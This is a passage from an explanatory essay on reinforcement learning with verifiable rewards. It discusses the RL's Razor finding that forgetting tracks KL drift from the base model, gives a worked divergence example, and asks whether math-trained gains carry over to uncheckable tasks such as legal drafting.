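Training can also make a model worse at things it could do before. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. In experiments on language models and models that control robots, those trained by reinforcement learning lost less of their earlier ability than fine-tuned models that reached the same accuracy on the new task.

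*RL's Razor* finds that the best predictor of lost performance on old tasks is how far the model has drifted from its starting version. The paper measures drift as the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions on the new task, which requires no data from the old tasks. It concludes that the amount of drift determines the loss and that the training algorithm matters only through its effect on drift.

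Suppose a base model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples mostly A and makes it more common. Imitating a teacher that always writes B would also produce a perfect score, but it would change the model much more. For any model π that always answers correctly, the divergence from the base model π₀ is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0^{\text{correct}}) + \log\frac{1}{p}$$

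where p is the base model's success rate and π₀^correct is its distribution after discarding wrong answers. The last term is the same for every such π, so the least possible drift comes from keeping the correct answers in their original proportions. In the example, that gives log(1/0.31), or about 1.2. Always writing B gives log(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

A model that perfectly imitated its own correct answers would reach the same minimum drift. The theory therefore favours training a model on its own answers over training it on someone else's, and gives no reason to expect RFT to do more damage than GRPO. It also suggests that capability gains require more drift than redistribution does. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, making it succeed every time requires a drift of at least about 6.9, nearly six times as much as in the example.

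Sampling from the current model doesn't guarantee that it will lose little of its existing ability, however. Both SDPO and GRPO do this, but SDPO lowered accuracy on other subjects and GRPO caused the 30-point fall on OMEGA's matrix problems. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models lose less this way than through imitation, but what they lose can still be important.

### Tasks without a checker

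Forecasts of these gains depend on whether a program can check the result of a task and whether the model sometimes succeeds at it. Both conditions hold for much programming work, so reinforcement learning can directly improve the model's performance there. Practice at combining steps the model already knows should extend those gains to somewhat longer tasks. If the model almost never succeeds at the combinations, developers may have to start with shorter ones or supply examples.

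RLVR can't train a model directly on tasks such as drafting a contract or advising a grieving client, because no program can check whether the result is good. Any improvement on them has to carry over from other tasks. The Countdown result shows that improvement can carry over without reinforcement learning on the second task. But the model had already learned basic Countdown, and its answers were still easy to check.

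The gains that Xu and colleagues report outside mathematics also come from tests with known answers. They used GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Compared with training on single mathematics problems, training on pairs improved results as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Mathematics | GPQA and MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 8B | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 14B | 6.1 | 0.7 |
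| 30B | 14.3 | 2.9 |

The gains were smaller outside mathematics for every model, and they didn't grow steadily with model size. The choice of training problems made some difference. When the researchers joined physics problems to mathematics problems, the 4B model scored 62.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 58.6% after training on mathematics alone and 61.4% after mathematics followed by physics. Its scores also rose in law, engineering and chemistry, which weren't in the training set.

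A model that gets better at multiple-choice law questions could also get better at drafting contracts, since both require legal knowledge and careful reasoning. But a lawyer drafting a contract also has to decide what the client needs, which risks matter and what the other side will accept, and a multiple-choice exam tests little of this. A forecast that RLVR will improve legal work in general therefore needs evidence from legal work.

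One way to test whether the gains carry over to legal drafting would be to train a model only on checkable problems, then ask experienced lawyers to compare its drafts with the base model's without knowing which is which. The drafts should be of similar length, because reinforcement learning often changes how much a model writes and judges may prefer longer answers. The comparison should also include drafting tasks the base model already did well, because no automatic check would show whether training had made the model worse at them.
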